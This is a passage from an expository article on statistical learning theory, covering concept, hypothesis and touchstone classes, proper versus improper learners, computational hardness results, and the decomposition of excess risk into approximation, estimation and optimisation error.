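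The proof uses results from communication complexity and graph theory, and Alon and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little insight into what the class looks like. In 2021 they left open whether a total class could capture the margin assumption with a VC dimension that depends only on R and γ, though they thought it unlikely. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) strengthened the general result. It describes a partial class that is learnable even online, where the learner predicts labels one at a time, but has no total extension that is learnable either online or from a random sample.

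Partial classes also need different learning algorithms. In an example from Alon and colleagues, X contains 1,000 points, and the class contains every partial concept that is 0 on 500 of them and undefined on the rest. No concept takes the value 1, so the VC dimension is 0, and a learner can predict 0 everywhere without seeing any data. But the rule "always 0" is not in the class. Suppose a learner has to return a member of the class, an undefined value counts as an error, and the data are spread evenly over the 500 points where the true concept is defined. After seeing 249 different points, the learner must still guess the other 251 from the remaining 751, and on average only a third of its guesses will be right. Its risk is then about 0.33, even though its empirical risk is 0.

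### Does anyone know the true concept class?

Formal definitions usually treat the concept class as given. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of quantum learning, assumes in a footnote that the concept class and the hypothesis class are both known and only the target is not. Critics object that nobody with a real problem receives such a list of possibilities. Kearns and colleagues considered the PAC model's strong assumptions about the target a major limitation. They pointed out that people who work with real data often assume little or nothing about the target and look for the best approximation within a limited set of rules. They wrote that designers of agnostic algorithms "give up the belief that Nature" has a simple explanation.

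Data can sometimes refute an assumed class but never prove it right. The eight observations from G2 in the earlier example fit the interval from 0.25 to 0.7 perfectly, so they are consistent with the false assumption that some interval produces every label without error. A larger sample would soon contain wrong labels that no interval could reproduce. No sample would refute the weaker assumption that the labelling is deterministic, because under a uniform distribution the same instance practically never occurs twice, so some function will always fit the labels.

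The usual reply is that a concept class is an assumption about the world. Hanneke and Moran note that any actual learning problem involves only one distribution P. The other members of C are the possibilities that the designer has not ruled out, and a theorem about C applies if P is in C. Whether it is in C is a question for experts in the subject, such as mangoes or weather, and their answer does not affect the validity of the proof.

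The choice of C still matters. If P lies outside C, the theorem does not apply, although the learner may still do well. Including every joint distribution in C avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee. C then contains the distribution whose labels are fair coin flips, independent of the input. Every rule has risk one half under that distribution, so no theorem can guarantee low risk for every distribution in C. A theorem can only guarantee risk close to that of the best rule in some touchstone class. Learning can also take more computing time under the weaker assumption. Conjunctions, for example, are computationally easy to learn only when the target is known to be a conjunction.

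Between the two extremes, a designer can assume that the data have some margin without saying how large it is. Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, developed a method for such assumptions, including that nearby points have similar labels or that the data form clusters with mostly uniform labels. They arrange the candidate rules into many classes, for example one for each possible strength of the assumption. Their learner trains on small parts of the sample, using a separate procedure for each class, and tests the results on the rest.

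With high probability, its risk is at most the lowest risk in any of the classes plus a term that depends on that class's VC dimension and on how many of the classes can be distinguished on the sample. The designer does not have to rank the classes in advance. If none of them contains a good rule, the bound still holds but is high.

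## The hypothesis class and the benchmark it is judged against

A hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner may return. Choosing H is a decision about the learner, whereas a concept class is an assumption about the world. The choice can be a poor one, as when someone fits thresholds to data from G2, but data cannot refute it because it is not a claim about the world.

The literature does not always distinguish the hypothesis class from the concept class. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024) give two readings of "hypothesis class" in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*. It can mean every function that might describe the true relation between instances and labels, so the class reflects what the designer knows. It can also mean the functions that some method, such as linear regression or a neural network, can represent. Only the second reading allows a separate concept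 class.

### Functions, descriptions and rules within reach

The members of H are functions, and one function can have many descriptions. A linear separator in the plane labels a point 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least 0. Doubling w₁, w₂ and b gives a different description of the same function. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, likewise distinguish a concept from the formulas, circuits and Pascal programs that can represent it. Risk and VC dimension depend only on the functions.

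The description does matter for computing time. Servedio counts a learner as fast only if the rule it returns is also fast to evaluate. Otherwise a learner could count as fast by returning the raw sample with an instruction to search all of H for each prediction.

A training procedure may also be unable to return some members of H. The definition of ERM leaves this out because it specifies which rule to return but not how to find it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* treats the search as a separate problem of optimisation. Diochnos mentions a simple case, the ε-cover, which is a smaller set of rules that has a member close to every rule in the class. If instances are uniform between 0 and 1, the 101 thresholds at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 form such a cover. Every other threshold disagrees with the nearest of them on at most 0.5 per cent of instances, so a learner that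 searches only these 101 rules loses very little accuracy.

The reachable rules can also depend on the sample. In *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane*, Eden, Glinskih and Raskhodnikova (2025) studied learners that return a triangle and label the points inside it 1. Their learner builds a limited set of candidate triangles from a small sample, then picks the one with the lowest empirical risk on a larger sample. Most of the proof shows that some candidate is nearly as good as the best possible triangle. For a permitted error of ε, the running time grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, compared with about 1/ε¹⁰ for an earlier learner that built its candidates from the whole sample. Halving ε therefore multiplies the time by about 64 instead of 1,024.

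Eden and colleagues also studied convex regions of a square. This class has infinite VC dimension, so they could not rely on uniform convergence over the whole class. Their learner considers only regions whose corners are points in a small random sample. When instances are uniform over the square, these regions very probably have few corners. Convex polygons with at most k corners have VC dimension 2k + 1, so uniform convergence holds for the regions the learner can return.

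### The touchstone class

In Valiant's model, a good rule is one that rarely disagrees with the target function. Under weaker assumptions, this standard can fail. If H contains only thresholds and the labels alternate across ten bands, no rule in H closely matches the target. If the labels are random, there may be no target function to match. Kearns and colleagues therefore introduced a *touchstone class* T, a set of rules whose best performance the learner has to match.

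Let opt(T) be the greatest lower bound of the risks of the rules in T under P. In the definition of Kearns and colleagues, T is *learnable by H assuming A* if there is a learner and a sample size m(ε, δ), bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, with the following property. For every distribution P in A, and all ε and δ between 0 and 1, the learner draws m(ε, δ) observations from P and returns a rule h in H that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

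R_P(h) ≤ opt(T) + ε.

The assumption class A is the concept class C. If a polynomial also bounds the running time, T is efficiently learnable. Where the problem has a size, such as the number n of Boolean variables, both polynomials may also depend on that size.

Under G2, the threshold at 0.4 has risk 0.34, the lowest of any threshold, so it meets the standard if T is the class of thresholds. If T is the class of intervals, the best member has risk 0.1, so the same threshold fails the standard for any ε below 0.24. A learner that returns intervals when T contains only thresholds can beat its benchmark by as much as 0.24.

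H usually contains every rule in T, and *Agnostic Learning* (Kanade, 2017) shows why ERM over the larger class then still competes with the best rule in T. Suppose the sample is large enough that, for every rule in H, the empirical risk is within ε/2 of the risk. Let h be the rule that ERM returns and t the best rule in T. The risk of h is at most its empirical risk plus ε/2. The empirical risk of h is no higher than that of t, because ERM could also have chosen t. The empirical risk of t is at most opt(T) + ε/2. The risk of h is therefore at most opt(T) + ε. The argument uses only one rule from T, so the sample size it needs depends on the VC dimension of H.

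Kearns and colleagues obtained several models by choosing the three classes differently. In the table, F is any fixed class of functions.

| Model | Concept class: any distribution of instances, with | Touchstone class T | Hypothesis class H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted PAC | labels given by a function in F | F | F |
| Standard PAC | labels given by a function in F | F | F or a larger class |
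| Probabilistic concepts | label probabilities given by a p-concept in F | F | F or a larger class |
| Agnostic PAC (1994 version) | labels given by any Boolean function | Any chosen class | Same as T |

In both PAC models that assume F, the target belongs to T and has risk 0, so opt(T) is 0 and the learner needs a risk of at most ε. With probabilistic concepts, even the best rule in T usually has positive risk.

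### What a larger hypothesis class buys

A *proper* learner returns a rule from the touchstone class, while an *improper* learner may return a rule outside it. Diochnos and Servedio instead define the terms by the class of possible targets. The two definitions are equivalent in the PAC models, where the targets form the touchstone class.

Pitt and Valiant pointed out that enlarging the class to be learned makes the task harder, whereas enlarging H can only make it easier, since any algorithm that worked for the smaller H also works for the larger one. Their main example concerns two ways of writing Boolean formulas. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins *terms* with "or", and each term joins literals (variables or their negations) with "and". A *k-term DNF* has at most k terms of any length. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins *clauses* with "and", and each clause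 joins literals with "or". A *k-CNF* has any number of clauses, each with at most k literals.

Suppose that a mango is good exactly when it satisfies this three-term DNF:

(yellow and soft) or (fragrant and heavy) or (local and not bruised).

To turn the formula into a 3-CNF, take one literal from each term in every possible way. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses:

- yellow or fragrant or local
- yellow or fragrant or not bruised
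- yellow or heavy or local
- yellow or heavy or not bruised
- soft or fragrant or local
- soft or fragrant or not bruised
- soft or heavy or local
- soft or heavy or not bruised

A yellow, soft mango satisfies all eight clauses, because each contains "yellow" or "soft". So does a mango that satisfies either of the other terms. If a mango fails all three terms, each term contains a literal that is false of it, and the clause made of those three literals is also false. The two formulas are therefore equivalent. However, some 3-CNFs cannot be written as three-term DNFs. For example, "(yellow or soft) and (fragrant or heavy) and (local or bruised)" needs eight terms as a DNF.

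A fast algorithm can learn the mango rule as a 3-CNF. It lists every clause of at most three literals and treats each as a new variable. It then runs the elimination algorithm for conjunctions, which starts with all the clauses and deletes any that a good mango violates. It never deletes one of the eight true clauses, so the final formula never accepts a bad mango. With n variables there are at most about (2n)³ clauses, so the running time is polynomial in n. For a rule with k terms, the running time is n to a power proportional to k, and Servedio notes that nobody has found a faster algorithm for constant k in the four decades since Valiant's paper.

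A proper learner would have to return a three-term DNF, and Servedio uses map colouring to explain why this is hard. The colouring problem is to decide, for a network of n points, some joined by lines, whether three colours are enough to give joined points different colours. No known algorithm solves this in polynomial time for all networks. Each point becomes a positive example in which that point's variable is 0 and all others are 1. Each line becomes a negative example in which the variables of its two ends are 0 and all others are 1.

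A valid colouring yields a three-term DNF that fits all the examples. The term for red contains every variable whose point is not red, and likewise for the other two colours. The positive example for a red point satisfies the red term. A negative example satisfies no term, because its two points have different colours, so every term contains at least one of their variables. Conversely, any three-term DNF that fits the examples gives a valid colouring when each point takes the colour of a term that its positive example satisfies. If the learner draws uniformly from these examples and ε is smaller than the share of a single example, it has to fit them all. An efficient proper learner would therefore give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for the colouring problem. That would make the complexity classes RP and NP equal, which most researchers believe is false.

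Pitt and Valiant proved that properly learning k-term DNF is hard for every k ≥ 2. For k ≥ 4, they showed that it remains hard even if H is enlarged to allow formulas with up to 2k − 3 terms. Such theorems apply only to the stated hypothesis class. Kearns and Valiant stress in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that another class may still permit efficient learning, as k-CNF does for k-term DNF.

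The larger class needs more data. For a finite H and a target that some rule in H matches, Servedio gives a sufficient sample size of (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, where |H| is the number of rules in H. With ten variables there are at most 3³⁰ three-term DNFs, so for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 about 360 observations are enough. The 3-CNFs are built from 1,160 possible clauses, so there are up to 2¹¹⁶⁰ of them, and the same formula gives about 8,070 observations. Both figures are upper bounds, but they show that using 3-CNFs makes the computation easier and the required sample larger.

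In an extreme case, a computer can learn only with a larger H. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor describe an example from 2020 in which all proofs and all formulas of arithmetic are numbered. For each proof i of a formula j, the touchstone class contains a rule that labels 2i and 2j + 1 as 1 and everything else as 0. Every rule labels exactly two numbers as 1, so the VC dimension is at most 2 and the class is learnable in principle.

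But no computer program can learn it properly. Suppose every observation is the number 2j + 1 with label 1. The class contains a rule that labels 2j + 1 as 1 only if formula j has a proof, and in that case the program must return such a rule. Its answer would therefore reveal whether formula j is provable, which no program can decide for every formula. Enlarging H to include every rule with at most two 1s makes ERM simple, because it only has to pick up to two numbers for which label 1 most outnumbers label 0 in the sample. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor proved that, among classes whose rules a program can list, all such examples are artificial in the precise sense that they depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to number the proofs.

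### Conjunctions without a true conjunction

When a conjunction produces the labels, the elimination algorithm learns it quickly. Kearns and colleagues studied the case where T and H are both the class of conjunctions but some other function produces the labels. They proved that no efficient learner exists for this case unless RP = NP, even if that function is a DNF of modest size and the learner is given the DNF.

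Their proof uses the set cover problem, an example of which is finding the fewest shops that together stock every item on a list. Each variable stands for a shop, and the target labels an instance positive (1) when at most one variable is 0. For each item, there is an instance with a 0 for every shop that stocks it. These instances are negative, assuming at least two shops stock each item. For each shop, there is a positive instance with a 0 for that shop alone.

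A conjunction of shops labels an item's instance correctly only if it includes a shop that stocks the item, but it mislabels the positive instance of every shop it includes. The distribution gives the items so much weight that the best conjunction must cover them all, using as few shops as possible. Since the learner already knows the target, Kearns and colleagues concluded that the difficulty may lie less in learning than in optimisation.

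Enlarging H, as in the 3-CNF example, does not always make learning easier. The class of halfspaces, which are linear separators in any number of dimensions, includes every conjunction. But Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) showed in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that even if some conjunction labels 99 per cent of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels 51 per cent correctly. Always predicting the more common label gets at least half right. Efficient algorithms can learn conjunctions when labels are flipped at random at any fixed rate below one half. The agnostic problem is hard because the 1 per cent of exceptions can follow any pattern.

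Kearns and colleagues also had evidence that no choice of H would make the problem easy. An efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions, whatever rules it returned, would yield an efficient learner for polynomial-size DNF formulas, and Valiant's 1984 work had left open whether such a learner exists. Suppose a DNF has s terms and half of all instances are positive. At least one term covers at least 1/s of the positives and no negatives, so its risk is at most 1/2 − 1/(2s). The agnostic learner would find a rule almost as good. A procedure called boosting could then combine many such rules, each slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one.

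*Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025) and *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (2025) reduced the best running time for agnostically learning conjunctions and disjunctions from roughly 2^(√n) to roughly 2^(n^(1/3)). The same algorithms work for both, since swapping 0s and 1s turns one problem into the other. According to the first paper, any further improvement would also speed up learning DNF.

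Restricting the distribution of instances makes more progress possible. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, describe the standard method for Gaussian-distributed instances. It fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, then predicts 1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a cut-off. Even when the benchmark is the best halfspace, the rule this method returns usually has a curved boundary, so the learner is improper. The speed gap between proper and improper learners has narrowed. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a proper learner for halfspaces that is as fast as the best improper learner when the required accuracy is moderate.

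Proper learners are useful partly because they can test whether a class suits the data. If the learner returns a triangle with low risk, some triangle fits well, whereas a low-risk rule of another shape would not show this. Eden and colleagues use proper learners in this way to estimate how far a picture is from being a triangle or a convex region. They leave open whether improper learners could be faster for these shapes.

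### Classes that only improper learners can learn

With unlimited computing time and two labels, there is little to gain from returning rules outside T. If the VC dimension of T is finite, ERM over T needs a sample close to the smallest possible size. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, found that this is no longer true when there are many labels, even if some rule in T labels every example correctly.

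Their example has d instances, and each label is either a star or the name of a set of instances. For each set A containing half of the instances, T has a rule that labels every member of A "A" and every other instance with a star. If any label in the sample names a set, that label identifies the true rule, and an improper learner can return it. If the sample contains only stars, the learner predicts a star everywhere, although that rule is not in T. It does badly only when A has substantial probability and the sample contains none of its members. Thirty observations are enough for a risk of at most 0.1 with probability 0.95, however large d is.

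A proper learner must always return a rule whose set contains half of the instances. Suppose d is 1,000, A is a randomly chosen set of 500, and the distribution is uniform over the 500 instances outside A, so every observation is labelled with a star. After seeing 100 different instances, ERM over T can return any rule whose set consists of 500 of the 900 unseen instances, since all such rules have empirical risk 0. But 400 of those 900 lie outside A, so on average the chosen set contains about 222 instances that should have a star, and the risk is about 0.44. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the sample size required by any proper learner grows in proportion to d, and that an infinite version of the class is learnable, but only by improper learners.

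The two kinds of learner need different sample sizes because the labels include names. If the labels were only 0 and 1, with 1 for members of A, the class would shatter any 500 of the 1,000 instances. Improper learners would then need a large sample too, because a single 1 would no longer reveal the whole of A.

Adding the all-star rule to T does not make every ERM succeed, because that rule would only tie with many others at empirical risk 0. An ERM that breaks ties in favour of the all-star rule succeeds, while one that favours large sets fails. The construction comes from *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013), which examined why some problems are learnable but not by every ERM.

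Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that a different method, the one-inclusion algorithm, is close to optimal for every multiclass problem. It takes the sample and one new instance and considers all the ways rules in T could label these points together. If several labels for the new instance are consistent with the sample, it chooses among them to keep the worst-case error rate low. Because it predicts one instance at a time, its predictions together need not match any rule in T. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) remarks that such algorithms are often very different from those used in practice. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also found that for multiclass linear rules, which are commonly used, some ERMs need a sample larger than necessary by a factor that depends on the number of labels. They gave efficient learners that don't need the extra examples.

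## Bayes risk, infimum risk and excess risk

A rule's risk is the expected loss of its prediction at each instance, averaged over instances drawn from P. If nothing restricts the rule, we can choose its prediction at each instance separately. A *Bayes rule* makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss at every instance, so no rule has a lower risk. Its risk is called the Bayes risk, written R*.

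### The Bayes rule for three losses

Let q be the probability that the instance x has the label 1. Under the zero–one loss, predicting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − q and predicting 0 is wrong with probability q. The Bayes rule therefore predicts the more probable label, and its chance of error at x is the smaller of q and 1 − q. When q is one half, both predictions are equally likely to be wrong, so P can have several Bayes rules but only one Bayes risk. With more than two labels, the most probable one is still the best choice, but it can be wrong more often than right. If three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the Bayes rule errs 60 per cent of the time.

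Under the squared loss, the best prediction is q itself, as in the rain example, and its expected loss is q(1 − q), the variance of the label. For numerical outcomes such as temperatures, the Bayes rule likewise predicts the mean outcome at x, and its expected loss there is the variance of the outcome.

The *log loss* applies to predictions that are themselves probabilities. If the learner gives the label 1 a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p when the label is 1 and −log₂(1 − p) when it is 0. The expected loss is

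−q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p).

Subtracting the value of this expression at p = q leaves

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth. It is 0 when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Bayes rule again predicts q. Its expected loss at x is the *entropy* of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For q = 0.9 the entropy is 0.47 bits. The expected loss is 1 bit for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.68 bits for a prediction of 0.99. It is infinite for a prediction of 1, which assigns zero probability to a label that sometimes occurs.

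The table adapts a comparison from Wu's *PAC Learning* (2019) and adds values for the running example. G1 and G2 have the same Bayes risk because, under both, every instance has label 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9.

| Loss | Bayes prediction at x | Bayes risk | Under G1 or G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero–one | Most probable label | Average probability of the other labels | 0.10 |
| Squared | Mean label | Average variance of the label | 0.09 |
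| Log | Probability of each label | Average entropy of the label | 0.47 bits |

Excess risk over Bayes also takes a different form for each loss. For the squared loss, it is the average squared distance between the rule's prediction and the mean label. For the log loss, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) use this identity in *The Universality Lens* to treat learning as approximating the true distribution. For the zero–one loss, only instances where the rule predicts the less probable label contribute. In the running example, a rule that disagrees with the Bayes rule on a fraction r of instances has risk 0.1 + 0.8r, by the earlier formula for random classification noise.

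### How the Bayes risk depends on what is recorded

Suppose the data come from G1, but the learner sees only whether x exceeds 0.5. Above 0.5, every instance has the label 1 with probability 0.9, so predicting 1 is wrong 10 per cent of the time. At or below 0.5, four fifths of the instances lie below 0.4 and have the label 1 with probability 0.1. The other fifth lie above 0.4 and have it with probability 0.9. The overall probability of the label 1 in this lower half is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the best prediction is 0, which is wrong 26 per cent of the time. The Bayes risk is the average of 0.10 and 0.26, or 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a learner that sees x itself.

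Discarding information can never lower the Bayes risk, because any rule that uses only the remaining information can also be applied when all of it is available. The risk may stay the same, however. Under G1, for example, knowing only whether x is at least 0.4 gives the same Bayes risk as knowing x.

A measurement can lower the Bayes risk under one loss but not under another. Suppose two kinds of mango are equally common, and one is good with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.9. Under the zero–one loss, the best prediction for both is "good", and the Bayes risk is 0.25 whether or not the shopper can distinguish them. Under the squared loss, telling them apart lowers the Bayes risk from 0.1875 to 0.165.

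Many authors call the Bayes risk irreducible. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019), a physics thesis, attributes the irreducible error to unobserved variables that affect the label and to measurement errors. Both causes depend on the choice of sample space. If the learner could also record whether a random error had reversed each label, the Bayes risk of G1 would be 0.

### The lowest risk within a class

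The *infimum risk* of a class H under P is the greatest lower bound of the risks of its rules, written inf R_P(H). The definition uses an infimum because a class need not contain a best rule. For example, suppose H is the set of all polynomials in x, and we use G1 with the squared loss. The Bayes prediction jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at x = 0.4. Polynomials of high enough degree come as close to this step as we like in average squared distance, but none matches it exactly because polynomials are continuous. The infimum risk of H is therefore 0.09, and every polynomial has a higher risk.

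Under the zero–one loss, the empirical risk always has a minimiser in H, even when the risk does not. On a sample of n observations, the empirical risk can take only n + 1 values, so some rule attains the lowest empirical risk in H and ERM can return it.

Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, define excess risk relative to the infimum risk. They call a rule a target function if its risk equals the infimum and H contains rules that disagree with it with arbitrarily small probability. There can be more than one target function, and a target function may lie outside H, as the threshold at 0.4 does in the earlier example, where H contains only thresholds above 0.4.

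Under G2, the infimum risk of thresholds is 0.34, and two very different rules attain it, the threshold at t = 0.4 and the rule that never predicts 1. A threshold at 0 disagrees with the Bayes rule on 70 per cent of instances, so its risk is 0.66. As t rises, the risk falls to 0.34 at t = 0.4, then climbs to 0.58 at t = 0.7, where the threshold rule disagrees with the Bayes rule on every instance above 0.4. Beyond 0.7 the risk falls again, reaching 0.34 when the rule never predicts 1.

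Suppose a learner returns the threshold at 0.45. This threshold disagrees with the Bayes rule between 0.4 and 0.45 and above 0.7, which together contain 35 per cent of instances. Its risk is 0.38, which is 0.04 above the infimum risk of the class and 0.28 above the Bayes risk. The threshold at 0.95 has the same risk, although the two thresholds disagree on half of all instances. A small excess risk over the class therefore does not show that the learner has found a particular rule.

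### Approximation error and estimation error

The two benchmarks divide the excess over Bayes into two parts. If ĥ is the learned rule, then

R_P(ĥ) − R* = [inf R_P(H) − R*] + [R_P(ĥ) − inf R_P(H)].

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which depends on H and P but not on the sample. The second is the *estimation error*, which varies from sample to sample and is the only one of the two that more data can remove. For the threshold at 0.45 under G2, the approximation error is 0.24 and the estimation error is 0.04. The class of intervals has infimum risk 0.10 and approximation error 0, because the interval from 0.4 to 0.7 is the Bayes rule.

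The table compares the two classes using the earlier sample of eight observations from G2. It takes the threshold at 0.25, one of those that ERM could return.

| Learned rule | Empirical risk | Risk | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Interval from 0.25 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.12 |

Both rules start at 0.25 instead of 0.4, which accounts for all of each rule's estimation error. The threshold rule's additional 0.24 comes from having no right end.

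The infimum risk is the sum of the approximation error and the Bayes risk, so it is 0 only if both are. These two terms correspond to the two reasons that Kandasamy, Dorador and Harding (2023) give in *PAC Learning* for why a problem may not be realisable. Some rule may label every instance correctly but lie outside H, or the labels may be random, in which case no rule is always correct. Under G2, the Bayes risk is positive for both thresholds and intervals, but only thresholds have a positive approximation error.

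Authors define approximation error differently. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) compares a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which splits the whole risk into two parts, with a paper by Bottou and Bousquet, which splits only the excess over the Bayes risk. By the textbook's definition, thresholds under G2 have an approximation error of 0.34, which includes the Bayes risk.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* also warns against equating these two errors with bias and variance, which they resemble. For squared loss, bias measures how far the learner's average prediction over all possible samples is from the Bayes prediction, and variance measures how much its predictions vary around that average. These two ways of dividing the error can disagree completely. For example, suppose the labels are fair coin flips, H contains only the constants 0 and 1, and ERM returns the more common label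 in a sample of odd size.

- Both rules in H have risk 1/2 and the Bayes risk is 1/4, so the approximation error is 1/4 and the estimation error is 0.
- The learner returns 0 and 1 equally often, so its average prediction is 1/2, which is the Bayes prediction. The bias is 0 and the variance is 1/4.

### Optimisation error

So far ĥ has been the exact empirical risk minimiser. Many training procedures stop before reaching it or cannot find it. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, therefore consider a learner that returns a rule h̃ whose empirical risk is within a tolerance ρ of the lowest. The excess over Bayes then has a third part, the *optimisation error*, R_P(h̃) − R_P(ĥ). They average the last two parts over samples and assume, for simplicity, that the best rules exist and are unique.

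The optimisation error can be negative (Rosenberg, 2018, *Excess Risk Decomposition*). On the eight observations, an inexact search over intervals might return the one from 0.35 to 0.7. This interval misclassifies the point at 0.31, so its empirical risk is 0.125, above the minimum of 0. But the label at 0.31 was a random error, and the interval's risk is 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the exact minimiser. The optimisation error is therefore −0.08.

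Rosenberg worked out the split for a problem on the unit square. One label has probability 0.9 on one side of the diagonal and 0.1 on the other, so the Bayes risk is 0.1. The classes consist of decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single coordinate. A tree of depth d applies at most d tests per prediction and can only approximate the diagonal with steps. The fourth column below combines the estimation and optimisation errors.

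| Maximum depth | Sample size | Approximation error | Remaining excess | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.162 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.121 |

With 1,024 observations, the tree of depth 4 has the lowest risk in the table. Deeper trees can follow the diagonal more closely, but this sample is too small to identify a good one. With 8,192 observations, a tree of depth 8 has lower risk than any of the trees fitted to the smaller sample. A larger class is usually expected to have a larger estimation error, and the table broadly agrees, though the remaining excess was slightly smaller at depth 4 than at depth 3. Rosenberg could calculate these figures only because he had constructed P himself, whereas in a real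 problem neither benchmark is known.

Bottou and Bousquet used the third term to explain when careful optimisation is worthwhile. In what they call a small-scale problem, the number of examples is the limit. The learner can then make ρ negligible, which leaves only the approximation and estimation errors. In a large-scale problem, computing time is the limit, so a learner that optimises less carefully can process more examples.

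Bottou and Bousquet compared four methods for training rules with d adjustable parameters and a smooth, convex loss: gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent, and a version of each that also uses the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters after a pass through all n examples, so each step takes time proportional to nd. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts them after a single random example, which takes time proportional to d. Reducing ρ, the allowed gap between the empirical risk reached and its minimum, from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of steps for gradient descent and multiplies it by 100 for the stochastic method. But with a million examples, one step of gradient descent takes as long as a million stochastic steps. Since the estimation error remains however small ρ is, making ρ much smaller than that error has little benefit. Bottou and Bousquet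 concluded that, for a fixed computing time, the stochastic methods reach the lowest excess risk despite being the worst at minimising the empirical risk.

### Three quantities called "generalisation error"

In many textbooks, the generalisation error of a rule is its risk. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) use the term for the generalisation gap, which is risk minus empirical risk. Other discussions of how well a learner generalises concern its excess risk. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* uses "generalization error" to mean the approximation error. A bound on one of these quantities may give no information about the others.

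The gap between risk and empirical risk can be near zero while the excess risk is large. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the threshold at 0.7 has risk 0.58 under G2. On a large sample its empirical risk will also be about 0.58, so there is almost no gap. Its excess risk is 0.24 over the class of thresholds and 0.48 over Bayes. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues make the same point about classes too simple to fit the data, whose poor performance in training predicts poor performance later.

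Conversely, when labels are fair coin flips, the memorising rule has a gap of one half but no excess over Bayes. Its empirical risk is 0, as before, and no rule has a risk below one half. The excess can also be 0 despite a gap when labels are only partly random. Under G1, a rule that repeats the recorded label at each sampled instance and follows the threshold at 0.4 elsewhere has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk equal to the Bayes risk of 0.10. If the random errors reversed 40 per cent of labels instead of 10, the gap would be 0.40 and the excess would still be 0.

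For ERM the gap does control one kind of excess. *Towards Understanding Generalization via Decomposing Excess Risk Dynamics* (2021) notes that bounding the gap is enough to bound the excess risk of an empirical risk minimiser. Suppose t is a best rule in H. On every sample, the empirical risk of the rule that ERM returns is at most that of t. Averaged over samples, the empirical risk of t is its risk, inf R_P(H), because t does not depend on the sample. The average empirical risk of the learned rule is therefore at most inf R_P(H), and so

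average excess over H ≤ average generalisation gap.

This inequality does not apply to the learner that always returns 0.7, because that learner does not minimise empirical risk. The inequality also applies only to the excess over H. As ERM over thresholds receives larger samples from G2, its gap and its excess over H approach 0, but its excess over Bayes stays at 0.24 or more.

The quantities also differ in how easily they can be estimated from data. Observations not used in training give an estimate of the risk, and hence of the gap. If convergence is uniform over H, the lowest empirical risk in H estimates the infimum risk. The Bayes risk is harder to estimate because, as noted earlier, a sample from G1 cannot rule out a deterministic labelling, in which case the Bayes risk would be 0. Estimating the excess over Bayes therefore requires an assumption about the concept class, for instance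 that nearby instances have similar label probabilities.

### Learners that beat their benchmark

Excess risk over the Bayes risk is never negative, and neither is the excess risk of a rule in H over the infimum risk of H. Excess risk over the infimum risk of a touchstone class T can be negative if the learner is improper. For example, let T be the thresholds and H the intervals. The interval from 0.25 to 0.7, which ERM found on the eight observations, has risk 0.22 under G2. The infimum risk of T is 0.34, so the excess over T is −0.12.

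This figure is the sum of two terms: the learner's estimation error within H, here 0.12, and the infimum risk of H minus that of T, here 0.10 − 0.34 = −0.24. When H contains T, the second term is never positive, and its absolute value is the most the learner can gain from the larger class. Under G1 it is 0, because a threshold is already the Bayes rule. Intervals then do not reduce the approximation error and may have a larger estimation error.

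### When the benchmark carries a multiplier

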